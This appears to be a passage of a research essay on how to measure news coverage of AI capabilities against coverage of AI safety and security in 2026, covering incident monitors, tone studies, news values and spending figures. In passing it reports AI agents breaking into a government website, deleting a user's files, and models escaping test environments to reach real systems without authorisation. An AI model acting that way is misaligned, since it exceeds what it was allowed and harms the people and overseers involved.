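The OECD's monitor gives a far lower share because it counts news events and requires an actual or plausible harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, gives the monitor's total as a record 435 incidents in January 2026 and its six-month average as 326. Incidents therefore make up about 1% of the roughly 30,000 AI-related events the monitor collects each month, and adding hazards would bring the share to around 2%.

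The number of incidents has clearly grown. The separate AI Incident Database, where human editors review each case, recorded 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The trend in their share of AI news is less certain. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk by the OECD monitor's team in January, described the share as stable. In November 2026, the OECD wrote on the monitor's homepage that incidents had "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". The share may have fallen during the year, or the two statements may cover different periods. Neither supports the idea that incidents make up a growing share of AI news.

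Long-term trends in the monitor are also uncertain, because the OECD introduced its current labelling steps only in November 2024. Until it has relabelled all the older entries, comparisons across that date may mix two labelling methods.

An incident count can also grow because people notice and report incidents more readily, use AI more widely, or experience harm more often per use, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. Dividing by the number of AI events corrects for general growth in AI news, but it doesn't separate wider use from more frequent harm per use. Mengesha and colleagues add that databases built from news contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread harms.

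The OECD's 14 themes for the monitor's entries include synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. In *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, published in February 2026, the OECD found that some themes had grown as a share of the coverage, some had shrunk, and others had come and gone. These shares compare risks only with one another, so a growing theme doesn't imply a lower coverage ratio. For example, cyberattacks could make up more of the news about AI harm while news about AI harm made up less of all AI news.

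Of 17 monitor entries dated 9 and 10 November 2026, eight are safety or security coverage. They include an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website, a scam that used cloned WhatsApp accounts, and an AI assistant that deleted a law professor's lecture notes. Seven are about other subjects, such as job cuts at Qantas, Norway's limits on new data centres, and pupils who cheated with smart glasses. The other two, about automated ports in China and automated reviews of disability payments in Bulgaria, could be counted either way. Two days are too few for a reliable estimate, but if about half of all the monitor's entries were safety or security coverage, these subjects would make up only about 1% of AI news events.

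That is much lower than the 12% to 20% of American articles that mention safety or misuse. Both figures can be right, because an article about a new law may mention misuse without reporting an incident.

### Opportunities against risks

The closest match to a coverage ratio comes from CARMA, a firm that sells media monitoring to companies. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* analysed 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 leading outlets in 37 markets. It classed 57% of all the articles as positive, and 69% of those about investment in AI.

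The firm repeated the exercise for the first half of 2026 with 6,006 articles from 45 markets. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) compares the tone of coverage in the two periods and how often it mentioned opportunities and risks.

| | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive articles | 57% | 47% |
| Negative articles | 13% | 28% |
| Positive articles for each negative one | 4.4 | 1.7 |
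| Opportunities, as a share of mentions | 72% | 67% |
| Risks, as a share of mentions | 28% | 33% |
| Opportunity mentions for each risk mention | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The balance fell by more than 60% when judged by tone and by about 20% when judged by mentions. Articles can become more negative without mentioning many more risks, for instance when they report on a company's dispute with a government. The headline "media turns against AI" could accurately describe the change in tone, but not the change in mentions.

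The 2.0 to 1 ratio of opportunities to risks is the closest of these results to a coverage ratio, but it counts mentions, so an article that lists four benefits and one risk would contribute 4 to 1 even if it was mainly about the risk. Its categories are also wider than capabilities and safety or security, because the opportunities include economic growth and the risks include job losses and privacy. Leaving out economic growth would lower the ratio, and leaving out job losses would raise it, so the true coverage ratio for these articles could be above or below 2 to 1.

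Differences in the corpus may also explain part of the change between the periods. One period covers a full year and the other six months, and the number of markets rose by eight. These differences could have shifted the averages even if no outlet had changed its reporting.

Sanchis also found that loss of human oversight received the most attention of any risk in 2025, but cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance overtook it in 2026. Under the four-class codebook, this is partly a shift from safety to security, which would not affect the coverage ratio. Safety research made up only about 3% of the topics in coverage of AI governance in both periods.

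### Three American newspapers before ChatGPT

A smaller study, *Disappointment or hype?*, shows more clearly how the choice of outlets affects such results. Coders read all 208 articles with AI as a central topic that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* published online from July 2021 to June 2022. They recorded whether each article emphasised AI's benefits or its costs, which included risks, problems and limitations. They agreed well, with an alpha generally above 0.80.

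| Newspaper | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs | Benefit articles for each cost article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* | 48 | 29% | 50% | 0.6 |
| *New York Times* | 60 | 38% | 43% | 0.9 |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 58% | 27% | 2.1 |
| All three | 208 | 46% | 37% | 1.2 |

Two of the three newspapers emphasised costs more often than benefits, but benefits were emphasised more often overall because the *Wall Street Journal*, which favoured them, published nearly half of the articles. If each newspaper had equal weight, the ratio would be about 1.04 to 1. The *Journal* is the most business-oriented of the three, and its emphasis on benefits fits CARMA's finding that coverage of investment is especially positive.

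This coverage is described as "cautious" because it lacked hype, not because it was mostly negative. Few articles made grand predictions about AI, and more described how it had fallen short of earlier promises, but overall the coverage still mentioned more benefits than costs.

"Costs" are also a poor measure of safety and security coverage. The most common cost, found in 53% of the articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. The four-class codebook would usually count an article about a model that can't do a task as capabilities coverage, because it is about what the system can do. It would count some of the other articles in this group as safety coverage, such as those about systems that behave erratically.

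The published breakdown of costs and benefits is closer to a comparison of capability and safety coverage. About 57% of the articles mentioned that AI was fast, capable or working well. About 10% mentioned its role in crime, war or security problems, and 9% mentioned unforeseen risks or AI out of control. Between 10% and 19% mentioned at least one of these dangers, depending on how many mentioned both. Articles that mentioned AI working well were therefore three to six times as common. This ratio still counts mentions, and it would be lower if the risk side included the safety failures among the 53%.

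These results are also old. They come from the year before ChatGPT, when AI news was much scarcer. Only five of the 208 articles (about 2%) mentioned fears of massive job losses, while economic risks appeared in about 10% of all AI articles in the 27-country corpus, which runs to October 2024. The two categories are not identical, but the difference is large enough to suggest that concern about jobs became much more common in the news.

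### Comparing AI with other news

A low coverage ratio might reflect concern about AI or come from an outlet that reports the dangers of everything. Researchers need a baseline from other news to tell these apart.

Piper and Pearman built a comparison set of 4,000 articles, drawing 1,000 for each of four regions at random from those their relevance filter had rejected. The filter had an F1 score of 0.85.

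| Region | Negative tone in AI articles | Negative tone in comparison articles |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| China, India and the Middle East | 12.8% to 14.7% | 14.9% to 24.5% |

North American articles were more negative in both sets. Cautionary lessons were also more common in the region's AI news, but the gap shrank once Piper and Pearman accounted for tone. They concluded that the caution mostly reflects a general negativity in North American news, and that only a small part is specific to AI.

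The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because the comparison set consists of rejected articles from a search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence", not a sample of ordinary news. Many of them mention the technology in passing. The language models were also asked to judge the portrayal of AI rather than the tone of the whole article. One version of the question was, "Is AI positively, negatively, or neutrally represented in this story?" The 40.8% may therefore mean that North American journalists are even more negative about AI when it is a side issue, not that their news is negative in general.

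The excess of cautionary lessons falls from 15.1 to 5.0 percentage points when the comparison is limited to stories that portray AI the same way, but this fall has a similar problem. A story that portrays AI as harmful will usually carry a cautionary lesson, so the limit removes much of the regional difference almost automatically, whether the cause is general negativity or a specific worry about AI. The remaining gap is fairly stable, at 3.9 to 6.3 points when Piper and Pearman leave out each newspaper in turn, but it doesn't show how much of the original gap was about AI.

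A better baseline for a coverage ratio would be another technology in the same outlets and over the same period. Medicines would work well, because trial results and new treatments correspond to capabilities, while side effects and recalls correspond to safety. Researchers could then calculate:

relative ratio = coverage ratio for AI ÷ the same ratio for medicines

Suppose that one newspaper has a ratio of 6 to 1 for both AI and medicines, and another has 3 to 1 for AI and 1 to 1 for medicines. The first newspaper's relative ratio is 1, so it treats AI like medicines. The second newspaper's relative ratio is 3, so it gives AI's dangers much less attention than its coverage of medicines would suggest, even though its AI ratio is lower than the first newspaper's.

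### Why the figures differ

A single corpus could produce nearly the whole range of published results. For example, a corpus might contain 1,000 AI articles about 500 news events, 10 of which are incidents. Of the articles, 380 mention a harm and 150 are mainly about some kind of harm, including 70 about safety or security. Another 350 are about capabilities, and 470 of the 1,000 are positive in tone.

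A researcher could correctly report that 38%, 15% or 7% of these articles are about risk, or that 2% of the events are. Another could report that 47% of the coverage is optimistic. The coverage ratio would be 5 to 1, which readers couldn't calculate from any of the other figures.

Some existing data could yield a real coverage ratio. Piper and Pearman have released their dataset of 12,924 articles, and the coding scheme and database for *Disappointment or hype?* are also public. Other researchers could apply the four-class codebook to the same articles, then check whether a corpus with a negative tone also has a low ratio.

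Differences in outlets and dates also affect the results in the table below, but the largest gaps are between studies that counted different things.

| Study | Corpus | What it measured | Result | Main difference from a coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 42,853 articles, January 2022 to October 2024 | Articles that mention a harm | 38% | Includes any harm, however briefly mentioned |
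| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 31,252 articles, same months | Articles that mention a harm | 40% | Includes any harm, however briefly mentioned |
| OECD monitor | About 30,000 AI events a month | Events classed as incidents | About 1% | Counts events, and includes job losses and privacy |
| CARMA | 12,000 articles, 2025 | Positive articles | 57% | Measures tone |
| Sanchis | 6,006 articles, January to June 2026 | Positive articles | 47% | Measures tone |
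| Sanchis | Same articles | Opportunity mentions for each risk mention | 2.0 to 1 | Counts mentions in wider categories |
| *Disappointment or hype?* | 208 articles, July 2021 to June 2022 | Benefit articles for each cost article | 1.2 to 1 | Counts poor performance as a cost |
| Piper and Pearman, North America | 2,832 articles, January 2022 to September 2024 | Articles that portray AI negatively | 33% | Measures tone |

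## What makes the ratio rise and fall?

The ratio of capabilities articles to safety and security articles can fall because journalists write more about danger or because companies launch fewer products. Suppose a corpus normally gains 1,000 AI articles a month: 400 on capabilities, 80 on safety and security, and 520 on other subjects. The table adds three unusual months in which the number of articles on other subjects stays at 520.

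| Month | Capabilities | Safety and security | All AI articles | Ratio | Safety and security share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 400 | 80 | 1,000 | 5 to 1 | 8% |
| Few launches | 200 | 80 | 800 | 2.5 to 1 | 10% |
| Busy for safety | 400 | 160 | 1,080 | 2.5 to 1 | 15% |
| Busy for both | 800 | 160 | 1,480 | 5 to 1 | 11% |

The month with few launches had half as many articles on safety and security as the month that was busy for safety, but both months have the same ratio. The ratio doesn't change when both counts double.

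A chart of the ratio should therefore show the counts too. One good design has two panels with the same dates, the upper one for the two counts and the total, and the lower one for the ratio. Both panels need a logarithmic scale, on which doubling and halving cover equal distances. The vertical gap between the capabilities line and the safety and security line then represents the ratio, because ln(C ÷ S) = ln C − ln S. It follows that:

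change in ln(ratio) = change in ln C − change in ln S

Taking logarithms of the two article counts also shows how much each contributed to a change in the ratio. If capabilities articles fell from 400 to 300 while safety and security articles rose from 80 to 120, the ratio would halve, from 5 to 2.5. The natural logarithms of the counts would change by −0.29 and +0.41, so the increase in safety and security articles would account for about 58% of the fall.

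Vertical lines on the chart can mark big launches and incidents, as well as any change of database or labelling model. To calculate the ratio for several months, researchers should add up the counts before dividing. If one month has 400 articles on capabilities and 80 on safety and security, and another has 400 and 20, the monthly ratios are 5 and 20, which average 12.5, but the ratio for the two months together is 8.

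### Why safety news comes in bursts

Journalists choose stories partly by news values, the qualities that make an event seem worth reporting. In a classic 1965 study of foreign news, Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge argued that events fit a newspaper best if they unfold between one edition and the next. For example, newspapers report the opening of a dam but not the years of construction. Their list of news values also included surprise, negativity and a focus on individuals, and Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill added conflict in a 2017 revision.

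A researcher who resigns publicly and accuses a former employer of endangering humanity offers nearly all of these, while a gradual loss of the ability to monitor what AI models are doing offers almost none until somebody publishes a report or something goes wrong. Gradual progress in capabilities has the same disadvantage, but a product launch presents months of it as a single event.

Galtung and Ruge also thought that a subject stays newsworthy for a while after it first makes headlines. An incident that would have got one paragraph in August might get a full article in September because readers now recognise the subject. The ratio could then stay low for weeks even if the number of incidents didn't increase.

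The economist Anthony Downs described what happens over a longer period in a 1972 essay on public concern about the environment. His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages:

1. The problem exists, and experts may be alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event makes people notice it, and they are both alarmed and confident that society can solve it.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, including what they themselves would have to give up.
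4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, bored or afraid to think about the problem, and often another issue takes its place.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but more than it did before the cycle began, partly because the organisations set up to deal with it still exist.

If AI safety followed this pattern and capabilities coverage stayed constant, the ratio would drop sharply in the second stage, climb back in the fourth and settle below its starting level. But Downs gave no fixed length for any stage, so almost any rise and fall in attention fits the cycle after the fact. He also expected the cycle mainly for problems that are not exciting in themselves and directly affect only a minority. AI safety might not lose attention this way, since new models keep producing new incidents. Attention could also come in repeated bursts, and the OECD found that some themes in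 reported AI harms come and go.

### Release calendars

AI companies decide when to launch their models, and their press offices make launches easy to cover. They can provide test results, demonstrations and executives to interview. They can also brief reporters in advance under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, which allows dozens of outlets to publish on the same morning. The communication scholar Oscar Gandy called such help an "information subsidy" because it lowers the cost of producing a story.

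Launches often come close together. For example, *AISN #77*, a July issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, covered new models from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). A researcher who compared that month with one without big launches might see the ratio fall and mistake this for growing concern about safety.

Coverage of a single model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6, can push the ratio both ways. While OpenAI was limiting access to the model at the US government's request, articles about the risk of cyberattacks would have lowered the ratio. After the public launch on 9 July, articles about the model's capabilities would have raised it.

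Companies also influence when safety stories appear. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic announced that summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. If either company had waited until autumn, some of the safety coverage would have appeared then instead.

Researchers can estimate how much launches affect the ratio by calculating it with and without articles about them. If 250 of the 400 capabilities articles in an ordinary month were about new models, removing them would lower the ratio from 5 to 1 to about 1.9 to 1. A trend that appears in both versions is less likely to result from the timing of releases.

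### The launch of ChatGPT

The best-documented shock to AI news is the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published in the six months before and after the launch. The articles came from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without paywalls, including the BBC, Fox News and the *Times of India*.

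They then ran software on the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI to identify "semantic frames", the types of situation that words describe. The verb "warn", for example, indicates a Warning frame, which has a speaker and a topic. The team chose 19 frames related to danger, such as Warning, Theft and Weapon, and counted them before and after the launch. Two people also read 200 danger-frame sentences from each period and judged whether AI was the source of the danger.

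| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with at least one danger frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger frames as a share of all frames | 1.76% | 2.19% |
| Number of Warning frames | 37 | 845 |
| AI is the source of danger, according to one coder | 35% | 64% |
| AI is the source of danger, according to the other | 31% | 67.5% |
| Articles that mention artificial general intelligence | 1.9% | 1.9% |

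The percentages imply that articles with a danger frame rose from about 50 a month to 377, while those without one rose from about 82 to 465. Before the launch, there were 1.7 articles without a danger frame for each article with one, and afterwards there were 1.2. This is not a coverage ratio, because one sentence about a stolen password could be enough to count an article as having a danger frame. But it shows that coverage of danger can grow faster than other coverage after a product launch, even when the number of other articles grows more than fivefold.

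Some of that increase may come from articles mentioning AI more often. The average rose from 8.8 mentions to 11.8 after the launch, which gave each article more chances to include a danger frame. If every mention had the same independent chance of coming with one, the extra mentions alone would have raised the share of articles with a danger frame from 37.7% to about 47%, a larger rise than the team found. The increase in danger frames as a share of all frames is better evidence, because longer discussions of AI don't automatically raise it. The hand labels are also better evidence, and they suggest that danger language in AI news became much more likely to describe AI as the threat. Much of that change came from worries about specific uses, such as fraud, and from vague references to "AI risks".

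It is harder to say that ChatGPT caused the change. Within six months of its launch, between mid-March and the end of May 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, an open letter called for a pause in AI development, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about AI's risks, and the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement on extinction. Monthly figures could show whether danger language increased in December, when people first tried the chatbot, or only in spring, when prominent researchers issued these warnings. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim to have established causes. They also note that Google, which they used to find articles, may favour recent pages, which would overstate the growth in total coverage.

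### Did fears of extinction crowd out other concerns?

The warnings of spring 2023 led to complaints that talk of extinction was distracting people from harms that AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Extinction risk counts as safety coverage, while bias and job losses usually belong under "neither". The ratio would therefore fall if stories about extinction displaced stories about current harms, even though the total amount of risk coverage hadn't changed. It would also fall if attention to both grew, but readers would then see more about AI's harms overall.

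An analysis from late 2023 looked for signs that attention to extinction risk from AI displaces attention to AI's present harms. It examined new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and the history of environmentalism. It used search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in extinction risk affected interest in 14 other topics, including present harms and the people and organisations that work on them, after controlling for interest in AI generally.

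The estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero for ten of the 14 topics. When interest in extinction risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3, and searches for the linguist Emily Bender, a critic of AI hype, rose by 0.4. In the raw data, interest in 11 of the 14 topics was higher after the spring than before it.

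The other evidence pointed the same way. Critics of AI's present harms gained Twitter followers faster during and after the surge, and President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, privacy and job displacement. Displacement therefore seems to have been small at most, but none of this evidence measures news coverage. The search data show only what readers looked for, and the model assumes that no hidden factor affected both kinds of interest, which its author admitted was unrealistic. The author also worked in AI governance and was closer to the researchers who worry about extinction than to their critics. To test for displacement in the news, researchers would have to label articles on each subject in the same outlets, week by week.

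### September 2026

The most recent surge began when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning because the two companies were racing towards superintelligence and risking people's lives. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

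The argument was not new, but it reached far more people than before. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) put the post's views at over 110 million on 9 September, and *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) put them at 159 million a day later. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million in its first two days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had made the public more receptive. He also suggests an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it.

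PBS News Hour opened with the risks of AI the day after the resignation. On 14 September, AI risk was the top story on the ABC, NBC and CBS evening news, according to *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026), written for a conservative media watchdog. Bonilla disliked the coverage, and Graham (2026), in *BROADCAST BIAS*, called it panic, but their complaints are also evidence that it was prominent.

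Nobody appears to have published counts of articles from before, during and after the surge, so it is unclear whether the coverage ratio fell sharply that month. Lead items show where editors placed a story, not how many articles they ran, and views on X don't measure news coverage.

The ratio might have moved less than expected, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at about the same time. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covered both the release and the resignation. If the new model doubled capabilities coverage while the warnings doubled safety coverage, the ratio would have stayed the same, even in one of the busiest months ever for safety news.

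The resignation was one of several possible causes. Newton was already writing about the worries OpenAI had expressed in a series of blog posts the weekend before. The heads of AI companies then called for a slowdown, which Hiscott and Hendrycks say drew more attention to the risks. The summer's breakouts had probably raised safety coverage too, so September would show a smaller change when compared with August than with the spring.

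A count would also depend on whether the codebook treats warnings as safety coverage. Coxon's post was about what future AI systems might do, not a particular failure, and OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) records the event as a hazard. Coders would find a surge in safety coverage if predictions of harmful behaviour counted, but would put many of the same articles under "neither" if the codebook required an actual failure.

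### Telling a trend from a bad month

A single month's ratio is weak evidence because safety articles come in clusters. Suppose the 80 safety and security articles in an ordinary month come from eight unrelated events with ten articles each. Chance alone would often produce five events in one month and 11 in another. With 400 capabilities articles in each month, the ratio would be 8 to 1 in the first and 3.6 to 1 in the second. About one month in five would fall outside that range. People also tend to study a month because something extraordinary happened in it, so the following months will probably look calmer whatever the long-term trend.

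Comparing the average ratio before an event with the average after it can still make an existing trend look like an effect of the event. Suppose the ratio starts the year at 8 to 1 and falls by 5% every month, and an event in September has no effect on it. The average would be about 6.7 for January to August and 4.9 for September to December, so the event would appear to have cut the ratio by about a quarter.

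Interrupted time-series analysis deals with this by using the months before an event to predict what would have happened without it. A simple version is:

ln(ratio) = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since the event

Here "after" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, and "months since the event" stays at 0 until it happens. The starting level is a, the earlier trend is b, any immediate jump is c, and any change in the trend is d. If c were −0.36, for example, the ratio would have dropped to about 30% below the level expected from the earlier trend. In the example of the steady 5% fall, c and d would both be zero.

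In the equation, any jump is permanent. For a surge that may fade, researchers can add a term for the first month or two and check whether the ratio returns to its old path. They should also fit the model to each count separately, since a launch in the same month can hide a jump in safety coverage. Neighbouring months tend to resemble each other because outlets publish follow-up stories. If researchers don't account for this, the result will look more certain than it is.

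A comparison series helps to rule out other explanations. If coverage of medicines in the same outlets also became more negative in September, the cause was probably not specific to AI. But no comparison series can separate the effect of Coxon's post from the effects of OpenAI's warnings a few days earlier or the release of GPT-6 Astra. Daily counts might separate some of these effects, but sources disagree on the date of the post. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) gives 8 September, while Hiscott and Hendrycks give 9 September.

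By early December 2026, only two full months had passed since the surge, too few to estimate a new monthly trend. Weekly counts would provide about 12 data points after the resignation, which could be enough to show whether safety coverage had dropped back from its peak. Confirming a lasting change in the ratio would take many more months, including some with few launches.

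## Does the ratio show where the money goes?

If a corpus has five capabilities articles for each one on safety or security, it is tempting to conclude that the AI industry spends about five times as much on capabilities. People who draw this conclusion may have any of three claims in mind:

- Coverage reflects spending. Journalists write more about whatever companies and investors put more money into.
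- Coverage drives spending. Investors and donors read about a subject and then give money to it.
- Coverage and spending both follow company announcements. A company presents a new model, reporters write about it and investors put in money, even if the investors never read the articles.

If a company doubled its safety budget without telling anyone, safety coverage would rise only if journalists found out for themselves. The claim that coverage reflects spending assumes they would. Now suppose several newspapers closed their technology sections. Funding for AI should later fall if coverage drives spending, but stay the same if coverage and spending both follow announcements.

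Researchers can't distinguish between these claims using a coverage ratio from a single period. They could work out spending from the ratio only if coverage reflects spending, and they would still need to know how many dollars each article represents.

### Articles and dollars

Suppose that a $10 billion funding round for an AI company gets 200 articles and a $10 million grant for safety research gets five. The funding round gets 40 times as many articles but involves 1,000 times as much money. That is one article for every $50 million of the funding round, compared with one for every $2 million of the grant.

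A researcher might try to convert between the two with a curve:

articles = k × dollars^b

Here k is a constant. The two cases give b = ln 40 ÷ ln 1,000, or 0.53, so coverage grows roughly with the square root of the money. By this curve, a payment that got five times as many articles as another would be about 20 times as large.

The conversion fails when there are many payments. On the same curve, ten rounds of $1 billion would get about 58 articles each, and together they would get nearly three times as many as one round of $10 billion. The number of articles therefore depends on both how much investors invest and how they divide the money.

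Small rounds may get no coverage. Mattina, who runs a public relations firm, advises startups that leading financial media are unlikely to notice a round under $100 million. This is one adviser's opinion, but if it is right, most AI funding rounds get little attention. Only 344 of the 5,505 private AI investments that Stanford HAI lists for 2025 are known to have reached $100 million.

The four-class codebook weakens the link further. It doesn't count articles mainly about funding as capabilities coverage, so the 200 articles about the $10 billion round would go under "neither". A coder might still count the five articles about the grant as safety coverage, because they describe work to prevent harm. The codebook should treat both kinds of funding the same way. If it leaves both out, the ratio will exclude nearly all the articles that report where money went.

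### News that starts with a company

The best-known evidence on where AI news comes from is *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), which analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets. It concluded that the coverage often amplified companies' self-interested claims about the value of AI. Nielsen's later review for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, reports that nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, and that 33% of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia.

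Nielsen's review cites similar results from elsewhere. Researchers in Canada found that the established press covered AI more as business than as science and quoted very few critics. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 studies from various countries and found that most reported coverage that evaluated AI positively and framed it in economic terms. Nielsen concludes that industry sources generally lead the coverage, which often takes their claims at face value. Many people in the technology industry believe instead that journalists are obsessed with "killer robots", and Nielsen accepts that such stories exist.

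This supports part of the claim about announcements, because it shows that companies prompt a lot of AI news. But none of these studies measured spending, so they don't show that spending matches the announcements. Companies also don't announce things in proportion to what they cost. A model that cost billions of dollars and a safety fellowship that cost a few million may each get one blog post.

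The British figures may also be out of date, since they are from four years before ChatGPT and comparable counts of sources since then are hard to find. Even between 2025 and early 2026, the coverage that CARMA analysed became much more negative. The biggest AI story of September 2026 began with a researcher who resigned in protest, not with a company's announcement.

### How much money goes into AI?

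The most widely used investment figures come from Stanford HAI's annual report, which counts money flowing into AI companies through deals. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control* gives the infrastructure spending expected from the four largest cloud companies in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists what the main philanthropic funders of AI safety gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The table adds up the Bulletin's rows. Those figures are often best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gave it to another.

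| | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate AI investment, 2025 | $581.7 billion | Private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $344.7 billion | Only financing such as venture capital, for companies that have raised over $1.5 million |
| Private investment in generative AI, 2025 | $170.9 billion | The part of private investment that went to generative AI companies |
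| AI infrastructure, 2026 (expected) | Over $650 billion | Spending by the four largest cloud companies |
| Philanthropy for AI safety, 2025 | About $0.55 billion | Grants from the main funders |
| Philanthropy for AI safety, 2026 (expected) | About $1.8 billion | The same, plus new funders such as the OpenAI Foundation |

Investment in AI in 2025 was about 300, 600 or 1,100 times philanthropy for AI safety, depending on which investment figure a writer chose. All three calculations are correct, but none compares spending on capabilities with spending on safety. The investment figures include money that companies will spend on salaries, sales and their own safety teams, while the philanthropic figure leaves out spending by companies and governments. None of the totals shows how much was spent on AI security.

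Investment also differs from spending. About $214 billion of the corporate total for 2025 came from mergers and acquisitions. Our World in Data defines an acquisition as one company buying another, so this money mostly went to the previous owners and did not directly pay for new research. Companies may also not spend investors' money right away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from Anthropic's financial documents that the company had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion.

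The figures can't be added together either. An investor might give a billion dollars to an AI company, which pays it to a cloud company, which spends it on a data centre. The same money would then count as both private investment and infrastructure spending.

Government spending on AI is much smaller than private investment, at least in the United States. Stanford HAI puts federal contracts and grants for AI at about $20.4 billion in total from 2013 to 2024, compared with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. Private figures leave out much more in China, where state-backed funds had put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies by 2023.

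*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement from a scientific meeting, predicts that AI investment in 2026 will exceed the annual output of one of the world's 30 largest economies. The meeting was held to encourage enough investment in safety research for it to keep pace with capabilities.

Philanthropic funders expected to roughly triple their giving between 2025 and 2026. The September surge in safety coverage can't have caused those plans, because the bulletin had already listed them in the summer.

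### Safety spending inside AI companies

AI companies also do a lot of safety work, but they seldom publish budgets for it, and they have become more secretive in general. According to Stanford HAI, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the dataset sizes or training times of several of their largest systems.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) describes how the company divides its compute, the processing power it uses to train and run models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of the compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose to measure compute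 partly because outsiders can check it more easily than most other inputs. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

If safety used 6% of research and development compute, other research and development used nearly 16 times as much. That ratio covers one company for about a week, and leaves out staff costs and the compute used to serve customers. The ratio for the whole industry could be far higher or lower.

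Even a small percentage of an AI company's spending can be a lot of money. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. If half of the $10 billion went on research and development, and 6% of that on safety, Anthropic would have spent about $300 million on safety compute in three months. This is more than half of what the listed philanthropists gave in 2025. The one-half share is only an illustration, but the calculation shows that the philanthropic total could miss most of the money spent on AI safety.

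According to a figure OpenAI published, its new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute cost of that work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). An accountant could treat this as safety spending or as a normal cost of capabilities research. OpenAI also stopped one type of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Those delays may have cost more than the monitoring, but they would not appear in a safety budget.

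Some work also serves both purposes. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it safer and easier to sell. Suppose a company spends $80 million on research that only advances capabilities, $5 million on research that only improves safety, and $15 million on research that does both. Its spending ratio is 19 to 1 if the shared work counts as capabilities, and 4 to 1 if it counts as safety. Articles that fit two classes cause the same problem.

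In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition for laws or agreements that would limit the compute companies use to improve AI. They think the boundaries are too fuzzy to measure perfectly, so they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than let real capabilities work escape the limit. This makes sense for a rule that companies might try to evade, but a spending ratio that used the same definition would probably be too high.

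More spending on safety doesn't necessarily mean less on capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the company takes the extra compute for safety from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. A company could therefore double its safety compute without slowing its capabilities research, and a reader who saw only the new safety figure would not know where the extra compute came from.

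### Safety's share of research papers

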